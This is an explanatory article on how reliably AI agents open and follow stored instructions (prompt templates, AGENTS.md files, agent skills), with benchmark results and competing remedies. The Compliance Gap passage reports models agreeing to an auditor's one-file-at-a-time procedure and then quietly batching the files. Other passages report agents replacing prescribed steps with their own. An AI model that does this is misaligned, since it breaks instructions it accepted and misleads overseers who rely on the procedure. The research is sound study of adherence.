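# How reliably language models follow reusable prompt templates and agent skills

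## Prompt templates, context files and skills, and how they reach a model

A language model has no record of earlier conversations unless software supplies one. People who want a model to repeat a job the same way therefore write the instructions down and supply them each time. These instructions take three main forms. A prompt template is a stored prompt with fixed text and slots that the user fills in for each use. A context file holds instructions that load at the start of every session in a project. An agent skill is a folder containing a written procedure, which the model opens only when the procedure seems to apply.

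Context files and skills are made for agents. An agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, using tools such as file editing and a command line. The program around the model, called the harness, runs those tools and selects the text given to the model. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming.

### How the three forms arose

The prompt template is the simplest form. People kept prompts that had worked and pasted them in again, and coding tools later let them save a prompt as a file and run it with a short command. A Claude Code user who saves a prompt as `deploy.md` in a project's commands folder can run it by typing `/deploy`. The harness then replaces the marker `$ARGUMENTS` with whatever the user typed after the command, as Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains. If the template uses `$2` for a third argument and the user gives only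 two, the model receives a literal `$2`. The user triggers the template, and the harness gives the model all of its text.

Context files came with coding agents. OpenAI (2025) says AGENTS.md, the most widely shared format, began as a predictable place for Codex to find a project's conventions, build steps and tests. OpenAI released it in August 2025 and gave it that December to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. By then more than 60,000 open-source projects had adopted it. Claude Code uses its own format, CLAUDE.md, and GitHub Copilot uses a third. *Agent READMEs* (2025) collected 2,303 context files for the three tools from 1,925 repositories. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) later took a census of 22,854 active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reports that 26.3% of those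 repositories had instructions for agents.

The harness loads a context file every time, so the model does not have to look for it. The model still may not follow it, and Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration". According to the AGENTS.md website, when instructions conflict, the file closest to the edited code takes precedence over one further up the folder tree, and an explicit request from the user overrides both.

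Anthropic introduced skills on 16 October 2025 in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and published the format as an open standard on 18 December. OpenAI had added skills to the Codex documentation by 20 December, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2025). The Agent Skills project, which maintains the standard, now lists Gemini CLI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot among the tools that support it.

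Skills are attractive because they save room in the model's context window (the text it can take in at once). Everything in a context file takes up room whether or not the task needs it, while a skill's procedure takes up room only after the model opens it. The forms have since begun to merge. Claude Code now treats its old command files as skills, and a skill may contain slots, so a user who types a skill's name is in effect running a template.

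### From the folder to the model

Every skill folder contains a file named SKILL.md. It opens with a short header that gives the skill's name and description, and the procedure follows as ordinary text. An invented example, a skill for a monthly revenue report, shows the layout:

```
---
name: monthly-revenue-report
description: Builds the monthly revenue report from the orders export.
  Use when someone asks for monthly revenue or the month-end sales file.
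---
1. Read orders.csv and keep the orders dated in the requested month.
2. For each region, compute revenue as the sum of quantity x unit price.
3. Leave refunded orders in. Do not subtract refunds.
4. Write revenue.csv with the columns month, region, orders, revenue,
   in that order.
5. Do not email the report to anyone.
```

Most of these lines are required steps, which are actions the model must take. The last line is a prohibition, which is an action the model must not take, and line 3 contains one of each. The skill has no explicit defaults, which are stated choices to use when the request does not say otherwise. An example of a default would be "if the request names no month, report the last complete month".

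The Agent Skills *Specification* sets limits on the header and recommends limits for the rest. Models process text in tokens, which are mostly short words or pieces of words.

| Stage | What enters the context | Limits and approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | Name and description | Name up to 64 characters, description up to 1,024; about 100 tokens for the two |
| Model opens the skill | Body of SKILL.md | Under 500 lines and under 5,000 tokens, both recommended |
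| Model needs more | Reference files, templates, scripts | No fixed limit; no cost until use |

A skill's name may contain only lowercase letters, numbers and hyphens, and must match the folder's name. The body has no required structure, and the format has no field for marking a line as compulsory. The project's validation tool checks only the header, so a skill can pass validation even if its procedure contradicts itself.

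This staged loading is called progressive disclosure. At the start of a session, the harness searches its skill folders and lists each skill's name and description. It gives the model only this list until the model requests a skill's full procedure. For the revenue skill, the list contains the header's text but not the five numbered lines, which stay on disk.

Claude Code limits the skill list to 1% of the context window by default. When the list overflows, Claude Code drops descriptions, starting with those of the skills the user invokes least. OpenAI's *Agent Skills* gives a cap of roughly 2% for Codex, which shortens descriptions first and may then leave whole skills off the list. If many skills are installed, the model may receive only the name of a rarely used one, or in Codex, no mention of it at all.

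The next step is triggering, in which the model opens a skill because it judges that the skill applies. Most harnesses leave this choice to the model and do no keyword matching of their own, according to *How to add skills support to your agent*, Agent Skills' guide for harness builders. If a user asks "how did we do in October?", the model has to connect that question with a skill description about monthly revenue. The user can bypass this judgement by naming the skill, with `/monthly-revenue-report` in Claude Code or `$monthly-revenue-report` in Codex.

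The model usually opens the skill by calling a tool that reads SKILL.md and returns the text as its result. It reads the skill's other files only when the task requires them. In an example in Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, a user asks for a summary of a PDF. The model reads the PDF skill but doesn't open the form-filling guide, because the task involves no form. When the model runs a script from the folder, only the script's output enters the context.

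Harness makers also tell the model how to read skill files. Willison (2025) reproduced the text that Codex gave its model in December 2025, which included the advice "Read only enough to follow the workflow". This saves tokens, but it could also lead a model to stop before the end of a long file and miss a rule placed there, such as the revenue skill's rule about email.

After that, the model works from the copy in its context, perhaps for dozens of turns. In Claude Code, the body enters the conversation as a single message, and the harness does not read the file again on later turns. When a long session fills the window, the harness replaces older messages with a summary (compaction). It then re-attaches the first 5,000 tokens of each skill the session has used, most recent first, up to a total of 25,000 tokens. A body within the recommended length can therefore remain intact, but a longer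 one loses its end, and a session that has used more than five full-length skills loses the least recently used ones entirely. Other harnesses may handle this differently. Agent Skills advises builders to exempt skill text from trimming, because the model otherwise continues without the lost instructions and no error appears.

### What public skill files contain

Many people publish their skills for others to use. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, collected 138,133 distinct SKILL.md files from 20,556 public repositories. The median body is 169 lines and 687 words long, well within the recommended length, but about a tenth exceed 500 lines. The files deal mostly with software work, and debugging and documentation each appear in about half of them. The sample is lopsided because 17,284 of the files came from one repository.

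Zhang and colleagues ran 31 automated checks on every file. Fourteen came from the official specification and Claude Code's documentation, and the rest from research on security and software engineering. At least one check flagged 91.8% of the files, but that figure makes public skills look worse than they are because it counts trivial faults alongside serious ones. For example, 44.3% of files had a heading that repeated the skill's name. The team warns against concluding that 92% of skills are broken.

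The most common fault, found in 52.3% of files, is a description that doesn't indicate when to use the skill. This matters because the model has only the description to go on when it chooses a skill. In 37.0% of files, the text includes code or examples that belong in separate files, and 16.8% contain clutter such as installation notes, changelogs or unfinished reminders. Files that depend on a particular model, operating system or folder path make up 5.8%, and the same share contain passwords or keys, the author's own file paths, or commands that switch off safety checks. Both kinds would cause trouble on someone else's machine. The counts come from matching text patterns, and nobody reviewed a sample by hand to see how often the tests for safety faults misfire, so the counts of those faults are best read as upper bounds.

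To test whether poor descriptions do harm, Zhang and colleagues built a keyword search over the descriptions of 20,000 skills and measured how often a query drawn from a skill's own metadata returned that skill first. Skills with sound descriptions came first 88.5% of the time, and skills with faulty ones 82.6%. With harder queries, built only from names and file paths, the figures fell to 26.7% and 24.3%. The paper treats these modest gaps as a minimum for the real effect, which is hard to reconcile with its concession that a language model choosing from the full list might narrow them. Because the test covered only keyword search, it does not establish how much descriptions affect an agent's choice.

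The team hypothesized, but did not test, that so many files have these faults because developers solve a problem in conversation with a model and then save the conversation as a skill, including local paths. The team also read the 419 files from popular repositories that passed every check. These ranged from a 24-line list of commands in the React project to a 220-line, eight-phase procedure from Discourse, a forum program, and they all contained knowledge specific to their own project. The revenue skill also contains such knowledge, since a model can work out how to add up a column but cannot guess that this company leaves refunds in.

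### Adherence and task success

A file can pass every check of this sort and still have no effect on what a model does. The relevant measures of a run are adherence and task success. Adherence, which many studies call compliance, is the share of the applicable stored requirements that the run satisfies. Task success is whether the end result is right, whatever method the model used.

Suppose one region had 100 orders in October at $50 each, and customers later returned ten of them. The revenue skill gives $5,000, but a model that subtracts the refunds gets $4,500. If each numbered line counts as one requirement, that run meets four of five, so its adherence is 80%, and it fails any test that checks for $5,000. A run that computes $5,000, writes the file correctly and then emails it to the finance team also has 80% adherence, but it passes a test that checks only the file. A model can also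 follow all five lines and still produce a wrong total if the orders export lacks the last three days of October.

The word "applicable" also matters, because a rule about refunds has no effect in a month without any. In that month, a model that subtracts refunds and one that doesn't would produce the same total, so a test has to include a month with refunds to distinguish them.

A model can fail to follow a skill at several points. It may never open the skill. It may open the skill but misinterpret an instruction, for instance by taking "leave refunded orders in" to mean that the rows stay in the file while their value is subtracted from the total. It may skip a step, such as checking the order of the columns before writing the file. Or it may replace a prescribed step with one of its own, which is called substitution. For example, a model that interprets line 3 correctly may still subtract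 refunds because net revenue seems more sensible.

Other failures come later in a session. The model may follow the ban on email at first and break it forty messages later, after several rounds of charts and corrections. Drift is a change in adherence as a session grows longer. Finally, an override occurs when the model follows another instruction that conflicts with a stored one. If the user writes "send this to Dana when you're done", the model cannot follow both the request and the ban on email. Not every override is a fault, since the user may be entitled to make an exception.

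These failures can produce identical output. A total of $4,500 might come from a model that never opened the skill, one that misread line 3, or one that read it correctly but used net revenue anyway. Better wording might fix the second case but would not fix the first. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a planned test of skills across four harnesses, therefore keeps the complete log of each run's actions as well as its final files. The files are enough to mark the result, but the log is needed to check whether the agent found the skill, read it and followed it.

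## Four views on how to make stored instructions reliable

People who build and study agents agree that these failures happen but disagree about how to prevent them. Some would write the instructions more precisely, some would delete most of them, some would move the important rules into software, and some would change how developers train and test models. Several of the people below hold more than one view.

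### Write more precisely

In *Model Downgrade Testing Hardens Agent Skills* (2026), the developer James Phoenix argues that if a skill works only with Opus, one of Anthropic's larger models, the model is making up for bad instructions. Suppose step 3 of a skill requires the agent always to use the test server, and step 7 tells it to deploy to production. Opus infers what the author meant, while the smaller Haiku follows whichever line came last. An author who tests only with Opus misses the conflict, which causes a failure months later when a colleague switches to a cheaper model or Opus resolves the conflict the other way. Phoenix therefore tests skills on progressively weaker models to find defects in the instructions. Phoenix accepts that some jobs need a strong model however well the instructions are written, and supports the method with experience rather than counts.

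Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They drew up 60 requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and wrote prompts that each stated half of the requirements for one task. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share fell to 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather.

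The guesses could also get worse when a model was updated. Accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. The models in this study (GPT-4o, o3-mini and several versions of Llama 3) are now old, and current ones probably guess better, but an author still can't be sure that the next version will guess the same way.

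Many context files leave much unstated. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from such files and found that 69.3% were explicit, but only 58.6% were explicit and also described an action an agent could perform. Some of the rest can still be useful, since a description of a project's layout can help an agent without telling it to do anything.

Yang and colleagues also found that as they added requirements to a prompt, accuracy on the stated ones fell by as much as 19%, so a prompt's author can't fix every gap by adding requirements.

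### Say less

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, thinks developers already prescribe too much. In a February 2026 interview on Lenny's Podcast, he advised, "Don't try to box the model in" (quoted from Versolexis's automatic transcript). He criticised strict workflows that make the model follow steps in a fixed order, and said that a model with tools and a goal almost always does better. He also argued that extra structure around a model might improve its performance by 10–20%, but that the gain disappears with the next model.

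Cherny described the alternative that July at Y Combinator, a start-up investor. The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter* quotes him recommending that the author describe the task, the guardrails and the conditions for being finished, then leave the model to work. In his view, the author's main job is to give the model a way to check its own work. His best example is the rewriting of Bun, which runs Claude Code's JavaScript, in another programming language. Opus 5 worked on it for 11 days with some human steering, and Bun's many existing tests showed whether each change had broken anything.

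The approach depends heavily on the check. Cherny also asked Claude to rewrite the Claude desktop app in Swift, Apple's programming language, and compare the two versions pixel by pixel until they matched. Claude was still working on it after two weeks, according to the interview extract in Daring Fireball's *Boris Cherny on Trying to Get Claude Code to Rewrite the Claude App* (2026). John Gruber, who writes the site, doubted that this was a serious attempt at a native Mac app. A pixel comparison checks only how an app looks, so a model could pass it with an app that behaves badly.

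Anthropic has applied the same thinking to its own product. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), by Thariq Shihipar, reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt (the standing instructions that the harness supplies) for Opus 5 and Fable 5 and measured no loss on its coding tests. The old prompt included an instruction to write no code comments by default, which conflicted with requests for documentation from users and skills. The new instruction is to match the comments in the surrounding code.

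Shihipar's colleague Cat Wu gave another reason in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). Some of the old instructions were right about 90% of the time, but the model received them every time. By her argument, deleting such a rule can make the instructions more accurate as well as shorter. Willison also quotes OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.6, in which OpenAI reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding tests.

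In *Vibing Drupal*, the Drupal developer Jacob Rockowitz describes deleting his AGENTS.md and skills after moving to GPT-5.6 in the Codex and OpenCode harnesses. One of the skills, Superpowers, had led the agent through brainstorming, specifications, plans, tests and review, but he found that the new model planned well enough without it. He also removed a set of Drupal best practices and noticed no significant decline in code quality.

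Rockowitz still uses a skill for Drupal.org's command-line tool and others that record how he maintains his projects. His new AGENTS.md requires the agent to label its commits as AI-assisted and to let him review changes before it commits them. He thinks older and cheaper models still need the skills he deleted. Anthropic has come to a similar conclusion, and Wu told Willison that the company's older models keep the full system prompt.

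This evidence is mostly about task success, not adherence. The advice Anthropic deleted was also general and written for every user, and a strong model is less likely to need such advice than one company's rule about refunds.

### Enforce the procedure in code

A model can understand a rule and still break it. Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *SIGIL* with a public skill for handling US health data. The skill requires the agent to check that an outside company has signed a privacy agreement before sending it a patient's information. They leave the model to judge whether a document contains health information, but enforcing the order of the steps takes no judgement, so a program can block the sending until the check has succeeded. In their view, better wording alone cannot ensure that the model keeps to that order.

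They also point out that a guard can block a bad action, such as emailing a report, but can't make the agent perform a step that it skipped. Their system therefore turns the whole skill into a program that runs the steps and calls the model where the skill needs judgement. This raised adherence with all four models they tried. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) argues more generally that rules without enforcement "collapse back into prompts", and proposes a language for setting rules for software teams and their agents.

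People who hold this view often care about the method for its own sake. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (2026) argues that an expert's workflow sets requirements for the procedure, so software that translates it must not change the steps to get better results. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives a customer-service example. A customer declines an extension and asks for a refund, but company policy is to offer a credit once before giving a refund. An agent that gives the refund immediately acts reasonably but breaks the policy. No model could infer that order from general knowledge. The paper treats telling the model the policy and enforcing the order as separate measures.

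Code can't enforce everything. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) considers a rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Software can block the payment, but something still has to decide whether "this has ruined my holiday" counts as a request for compensation.

### Train and test for adherence

In *The Compliance Gap*, Kwan Soo Shin (2026) traces the problem to how developers train models. Shin describes an auditor who tells an assistant to open fifty files one at a time. The assistant agrees, then processes all fifty in a single batch. Developers train assistants partly on ratings of their answers. If the rating covers only the text, taking the shortcut earns the same reward as opening every file whenever the resulting reports read the same. The shortcut also takes fewer actions, so training gives the model no reason to prefer the prescribed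 method. Shin adds that nobody can reliably detect the difference from the text alone, so tests need a log of the assistant's actions.

In Shin's tests, six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, never followed the file-reading instruction under its default wording. But they kept an audit trail 97% of the time when told to, which Shin attributes to training that rewards written reasons. The models are old, and Shin's argument applies only where the reward ignores actions. Compliance also rose from 0% to 75% without retraining when Shin removed the tools for delegating work, which supports enforcement at least as well as it supports training.

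There is more direct evidence that rewarding results can weaken adherence. When *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) rewarded a small model only for its final answer, its accuracy rose but it got worse at calling the right helper agents. *AgentLTL* (2026) included adherence in the reward, and both adherence and correctness improved. But *RLVP* (2026) found that rewarding rule-following helped when the rules helped achieve the result and did harm when they did not.

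Ding and others argue for better tests. In *OCTOBENCH*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored eight models on coding tasks, using a checklist of rules for each task. The models passed 80–86% of the individual checks but satisfied the whole list in only 10–28% of tasks, and a test of the finished code could miss many of those lapses. *Skill Coverage* (2026) adds that a test exercises a rule only if the run reaches a situation where the rule applies. For example, a test exercises the revenue skill's rule on refunds only if the run involves a refund.

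### Where the views are compatible

An author could apply all four views to the revenue skill. When shortening it, the author should keep the line about refunds, because the model can't guess it. The author might cut the instruction to read `orders.csv` and could add a check of the total against the finance team's figure. To make the skill more precise, the author would also add the default month that it lacks. The harness could withhold the email tool, and the author could test the skill on a month with refunds and inspect the log.

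Wendy Breiding of Microsoft recommends a similar mixture in *Instructions Hygiene* (2026). She argues that new models need less guidance on procedure but must be told when an old-looking folder is still in use, or which of two reasonable designs a team has chosen. She would write down those facts and the hard constraints, and leave formatting to the tools that already enforce it. Shihipar also wants skills to contain team-specific knowledge, and he exempts "highly important areas" from his advice against constraints.

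The payments company Ramp combines short prompts with enforced limits. In Anthropic's *Office Hours*, Ramp's technology chief, Rahul Sengottuvelu, told Cherny that prompts should say what to do, not how to do it. His colleague Austin Ray added that Ramp also uses hard controls so that an agent never gets the opportunity to do certain things.

Those who argue for precision and those who argue for brevity are therefore often talking about different sentences. Phoenix's examples are mostly gaps and contradictions, while Anthropic mostly cut general advice and rules with too many exceptions. They still disagree about how much to leave to the model. Phoenix wants the model to execute the instructions without interpreting them, and Shihipar wants it to use judgement. Text that is explicit enough for Haiku may constrain Fable too much. Anthropic handles this by using a different system prompt for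 each model, but Breiding advises against writing for particular models because they change so fast.

The views also differ on tasks where the steps matter as well as the result. Cherny's approach lets the model choose its method as long as the result passes the check. That isn't enough for an audit that requires opening every file, unless the check also covers the log of the steps taken.

### The questions in dispute

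Five questions of fact divide the views, and the answers affect which remedy is worth trying.

- **Does failure lie in opening the skill or in following it?** Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Use*, found both failures when they tested eight models in Claude Code and Codex. In Claude Code, GPT-5.5 opened the right skill in 97% of runs but then met only about 62% of its required steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened it in just 32% of runs, and followed it almost as well when it did.
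- **Do departures do harm?** If a capable model's own method usually works as well as the prescribed one, Cherny's advice is sound for most jobs and low adherence may not matter much. If departures often spoil the result, the case for the other remedies is stronger. Where the procedure is itself a requirement, a departure is a failure whatever the result.
- **Does wording change behaviour enough?** Anthropic tells users that specific, concise instructions make Claude more reliable, while Dantanarayana and colleagues consider wording insufficient on its own. Both can be right. A rule that fails once in twenty runs may be good enough for code comments and unacceptable for health records.
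- **Does adherence last through a session?** Anthropic warns that Claude may start "forgetting" earlier instructions as its context fills. A skill that passes short tests could then fail in long use, however well its author wrote it. A rule in code would still hold.
- **What does enforcement cost?** Someone has to translate the procedure into a program without changing its meaning, and update the program whenever the procedure changes. Cherny expects better models to make such structure obsolete. Dantanarayana and colleagues reply that it can save money, because the model no longer has to keep working out which step comes next.

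## Whether agents open a skill and follow it once it is open

Han and colleagues published Skill-Use, the most detailed test of these two failures, in August 2026. It pairs 79 real skills with 177 tasks in nine fields, including databases, security and business operations. The team started from 105,586 public skills on GitHub, kept those whose rules can be checked in a run's log or files, and added some from two earlier benchmarks. In each task the agent works on real files inside an isolated container. The request is worded like an ordinary user's, and the agent starts with only the skill's name, description and file path.

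### How Skill-Use scores a run

A model can meet many of a skill's requirements without reading it. Han and colleagues therefore hid each skill and asked whether a strong model would still meet each requirement, using only the request and general good practice. They dropped the requirements it would meet. They would keep, for example, a requirement to limit traffic to a web service per user at the skill's own threshold, since a model without the skill might well limit traffic per network address. Reviewer models from different companies then tried to refute each remaining requirement. The average task ended up with 4.8 requirements that depend on the skill.

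The benchmark has three measures. Trigger is 1 if the agent opened the skill and 0 if it did not. Compliance is the weighted share of required steps that the agent carried out. Boundary is the weighted share of prohibitions that it respected. With g for Trigger, C for Compliance and B for Boundary, the combined score is

SU = g × (0.7C + 0.3B)

Suppose three required steps of the revenue skill remain after the check: leave refunded orders in, name the file `revenue.csv`, and put the columns in the given order. Prohibitions on subtracting refunds and emailing the report also remain, and every item has equal weight within its group. An agent opens the skill, gets the column order wrong and emails the report, but otherwise follows the skill. It completes two of the three steps, so C is 2/3, and obeys one of the two prohibitions, so B is 1/2. SU is therefore 0.7 × 0.667 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about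 0.62. An agent that never opens the skill scores 0, even if it produces a perfect file.

Programs score the items that a fixed rule can check, and GPT-5.4 judges the rest. In an audit by five people, pairs of annotators agreed on 86 of 100 items. When the team scored 83 runs three times each, the standard deviation within a run was 0.14, so the averages for each model are more reliable than any single run's score.

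### Opening and following are separate problems

The table gives results for all eight models in both harnesses. "Opened" is the share of runs in which the agent opened the skill, and "adherence" is Compliance in those runs only.

| Model | Claude Code: opened | Adherence | SU | Codex: opened | Adherence | SU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 0.625 | 0.613 | 97% | 0.490 | 0.503 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97% | 0.606 | 0.599 | 84% | 0.626 | 0.535 |
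| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 0.638 | 0.597 | 88% | 0.626 | 0.559 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 83% | 0.592 | 0.501 | 86% | 0.497 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 45% | 0.590 | 0.318 | 68% | 0.304 | 0.238 |
| GLM-5.1 | 32% | 0.638 | 0.267 | 71% | 0.599 | 0.421 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32% | 0.588 | 0.250 | 65% | 0.571 | 0.379 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 34% | 0.576 | 0.190 | 71% | 0.529 | 0.374 |

The best score was 0.613, and no model's adherence averaged above 0.638 even when it had opened the skill. Opening a skill and following it are separate abilities. In Claude Code, for example, GLM-5.1 opened the skill in only a third of runs, but in those runs it followed the skill as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did.

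The ranking of models depends on the harness. GPT-5.5 came first in Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.8 came first in Codex, while Kimi-K2.6 opened skills twice as often in Codex as in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 opened skills equally often in both but carried out far fewer of the steps in Codex. Part of that drop may come from the turn limits, which were 120 in Claude Code and 80 in Codex. The team set different limits on the grounds that Claude Code counts opening a skill as a step. But 40 more turns is a large allowance for one extra step, and some agents in Codex may have run out of turns.

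For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.6-Max in Claude Code, the SU scores in the main results are about 0.06 higher than in the paper's sensitivity analysis. The lower scores fit the opening rates better. The check for requirements that depend on the skill was also imperfect. The published averages imply that when DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 did not open a skill in Claude Code, they still completed roughly a third of its required steps. Scoring unopened runs as 0 therefore overstates the benefit of opening a skill.

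Other studies find that models depart from text they are given. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) reports that when weaker models had the skill placed directly in their context, 86% of the failed runs violated a requirement stated in it. The count covers only failures, so the rate across all runs may differ. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, classified 528 runs with a skill available and found guidance ignored or misapplied in 10% of them. They classified each run by the main thing that happened in it, so smaller lapses would not be counted.

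Following only half of a skill can be worse than having no skill. Han and colleagues took 779 Claude Code runs in which the agent had opened the skill, and paired each with a run by the same model on the same task with no skills installed. Runs with an SU below about 0.5 completed less of the task than the paired runs without skills, and runs above it completed more. The researchers' explanation is that a model commits to the skill's tools or format, abandons the procedure partway, and ends up with neither the skill's result nor the one it would have produced without the skill. The comparison cannot prove this, because an agent that struggled for some other reason would score low on both SU and task completion.

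### Why a model leaves a skill closed

Han and colleagues ran the same tasks twice in Codex to isolate the effect of having to open the skill. They first gave the model the usual name, description and path, then compared this with putting the whole skill into the starting instructions. Preloading the skill raised scores, mostly for models that had seldom opened skills on their own. When a model used the skill in both versions, its scores were nearly the same. Preloading helped the model recognise that the skill applied, but did little to make it follow the steps. Scores rose most for skills with obscure names, such as `moltbook-validator` and `tdd`.

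Models may have less trouble choosing a skill than deciding to look for one. *The Router Within* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B, which predates the skill format, on 175 tasks that each called for a skill, and the model read one on only two of them. When the researchers made it start by picking a skill from the list and reading it, its score rose to 0.834. The model could usually tell which skill was relevant, but it was not in the habit of opening one. The paper attributes that habit to training in a particular harness, which may help explain why the same model opens skills at such different rates in Claude Code and Codex.

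A longer list of skills also makes a model less likely to open any. Han and colleagues installed the right skill in Claude Code, first by itself and then with 9, 19 or 29 randomly chosen others. Opening rates fell when the library grew from one skill to ten, especially for weaker models, and changed little after that. When the agent failed to open the right skill, it nearly always opened none. It chose a wrong skill in only a few percent of runs, usually one with a broad description, such as `software-architecture`.

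By contrast, Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 in Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI opened too many skills. As the library grew from 5 skills to 100, the share of opened skills that matched the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. With 100 skills, the agents still found more than half of the right ones, but they opened many others too. Task success changed little, from 36.4% to 39.3%, so opening the extra skills does not seem to have done much harm.

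Loading every skill in full would remove the agent's decision about whether to open one, but it has drawbacks. *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (2026) found that showing names and descriptions first used fewer tokens, gave more reliable results and led to better choices of skill, although it took longer. Han and colleagues' preloading worked under easier conditions, because they loaded only the skill the task needed, which requires someone to know which skill that is.

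Models also open skills that they don't need. Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that shared a topic with a skill but did not need its procedure, such as writing a release note for software that the skill helps to build. Across six models in Claude Code, those that used skills best on suitable tasks tended to be the worst at avoiding them on these 53. The evidence for this is thin, since the models behaved alike on 44 of the tasks. On the other nine, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each opened the skill needlessly seven times. Stronger instructions to use skills could make models open them needlessly more often.

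### Opening rates on other tasks and newer models

*Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also found that most agents open skills unreliably. The team collected 83 skills for finding flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. They tested seven pairings of model and harness, and only GPT-5.5 in Codex opened skills consistently across all the audits. After running DeepSeek-V4-Pro in different harnesses, they concluded that how much a skill helps depends more on the model than on the harness. This does not contradict Skill-Use, because Gao and colleagues scored agents on the flaws they found, whereas Han and colleagues scored whether an agent opened the skill and followed it.

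Newer models may now rarely fail to open a skill. In *Learning by Doing* (November 2026), models including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna read a skill in 93–100% of runs on three benchmarks. However, a program had compiled these skills from logs of successful runs, in some cases on the same task, so their relevance was probably more obvious than a typical public skill's.

Failures to open a skill compound when a job needs several. In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) calculate that an agent with a 60% chance of opening each of four skills will open all four only 13% of the time, assuming the four decisions are independent. At 97% each, the figure is 89%. They plan to measure actual rates in 20,400 trials with Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol across four harnesses, repeating each request under identical conditions. Dong and colleagues plan to use eleven current models to compare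 a hand-picked skill with a library from which the agent must choose. Neither study has reported results yet.

### Vercel's test of its own documentation

In January 2026, Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, tested a skill containing the documentation for Next.js 16, which was too new for the models behind coding agents to have learned in training. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports that the agent never opened the skill in 56% of cases. With the skill available, the agent passed 53% of the tests, the same share as with no documentation.

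Vercel then added a sentence to AGENTS.md telling the agent to use the skill. With this addition, the agent opened the skill in more than 95% of cases and passed 79% of the tests. The wording of that sentence made a large difference. When told that it must invoke the skill, the agent read the documentation first and paid too little attention to the project. In one test, it wrote the new page correctly but missed a necessary change to the project's configuration file. When told to explore the project first and then invoke the skill, it got both right.

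Vercel got its best result without the skill. It put an 8-kilobyte index in AGENTS.md listing where the agent could find each topic in the documentation, which stayed in separate files. With this index, the agent passed every test. Vercel's explanation is that the agent no longer had to decide whether to look anything up, or whether to do so before or after exploring the project.

Vercel was testing documentation for its own product on tests it wrote, and its post does not name the model. The published percentages all fit a suite of 19 tests, which would make the gap between 79% and 100% four tests. The index also came with an instruction to rely on the documentation over remembered knowledge, so the location of the text may not explain the whole gain. Vercel had expected the skill to perform better, which makes a bias towards AGENTS.md less likely. In March, it began including an AGENTS.md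 file in new projects by default (Next.js, 2026).

The advantage has since disappeared for the strongest models. On Next.js's public results page in November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Terra passed every test with or without the documentation in AGENTS.md. Sonnet 4.6, measured in April, improved from 43% to 75% with it. A test counts as passed if any of four attempts succeeds. Newer models may have learned Next.js 16 in training or worked it out from the installed code, but they would not learn a company's private rule about refunds in either way.

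Vercel also suggested that skills suit procedures that a user starts deliberately, such as upgrading a project. Next.js' test of two migration skills with Claude Opus 4.8 supports this. With the skill, the agent met all six criteria in one migration and all seven in the other, compared with three and six with the bundled documentation. Each figure comes from a single run, and the automatic scoring was unreliable. When the developers checked the log of one run without documentation or skill, they found that the run had earned five of its seven points.

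### From a hand-picked skill to a search through 34,198

Most tests of skills give the agent a skill already chosen for the task. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, removed that help one step at a time. They used 84 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that supplies hand-written skills for each task, and a collection of 34,198 public skills. Claude Opus 4.6 ran in Claude Code and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B ran in Qwen Code. Each model attempted every task three times under each condition.

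| Skills available to the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 pass rate | Qwen3.5 pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| The same skills, with the choice left to the agent | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| The same skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Five skills found by searching a collection that includes the hand-written ones | 40.1% | 26.7% |
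| Five skills found by searching a collection without them | 38.4% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 20.5% |

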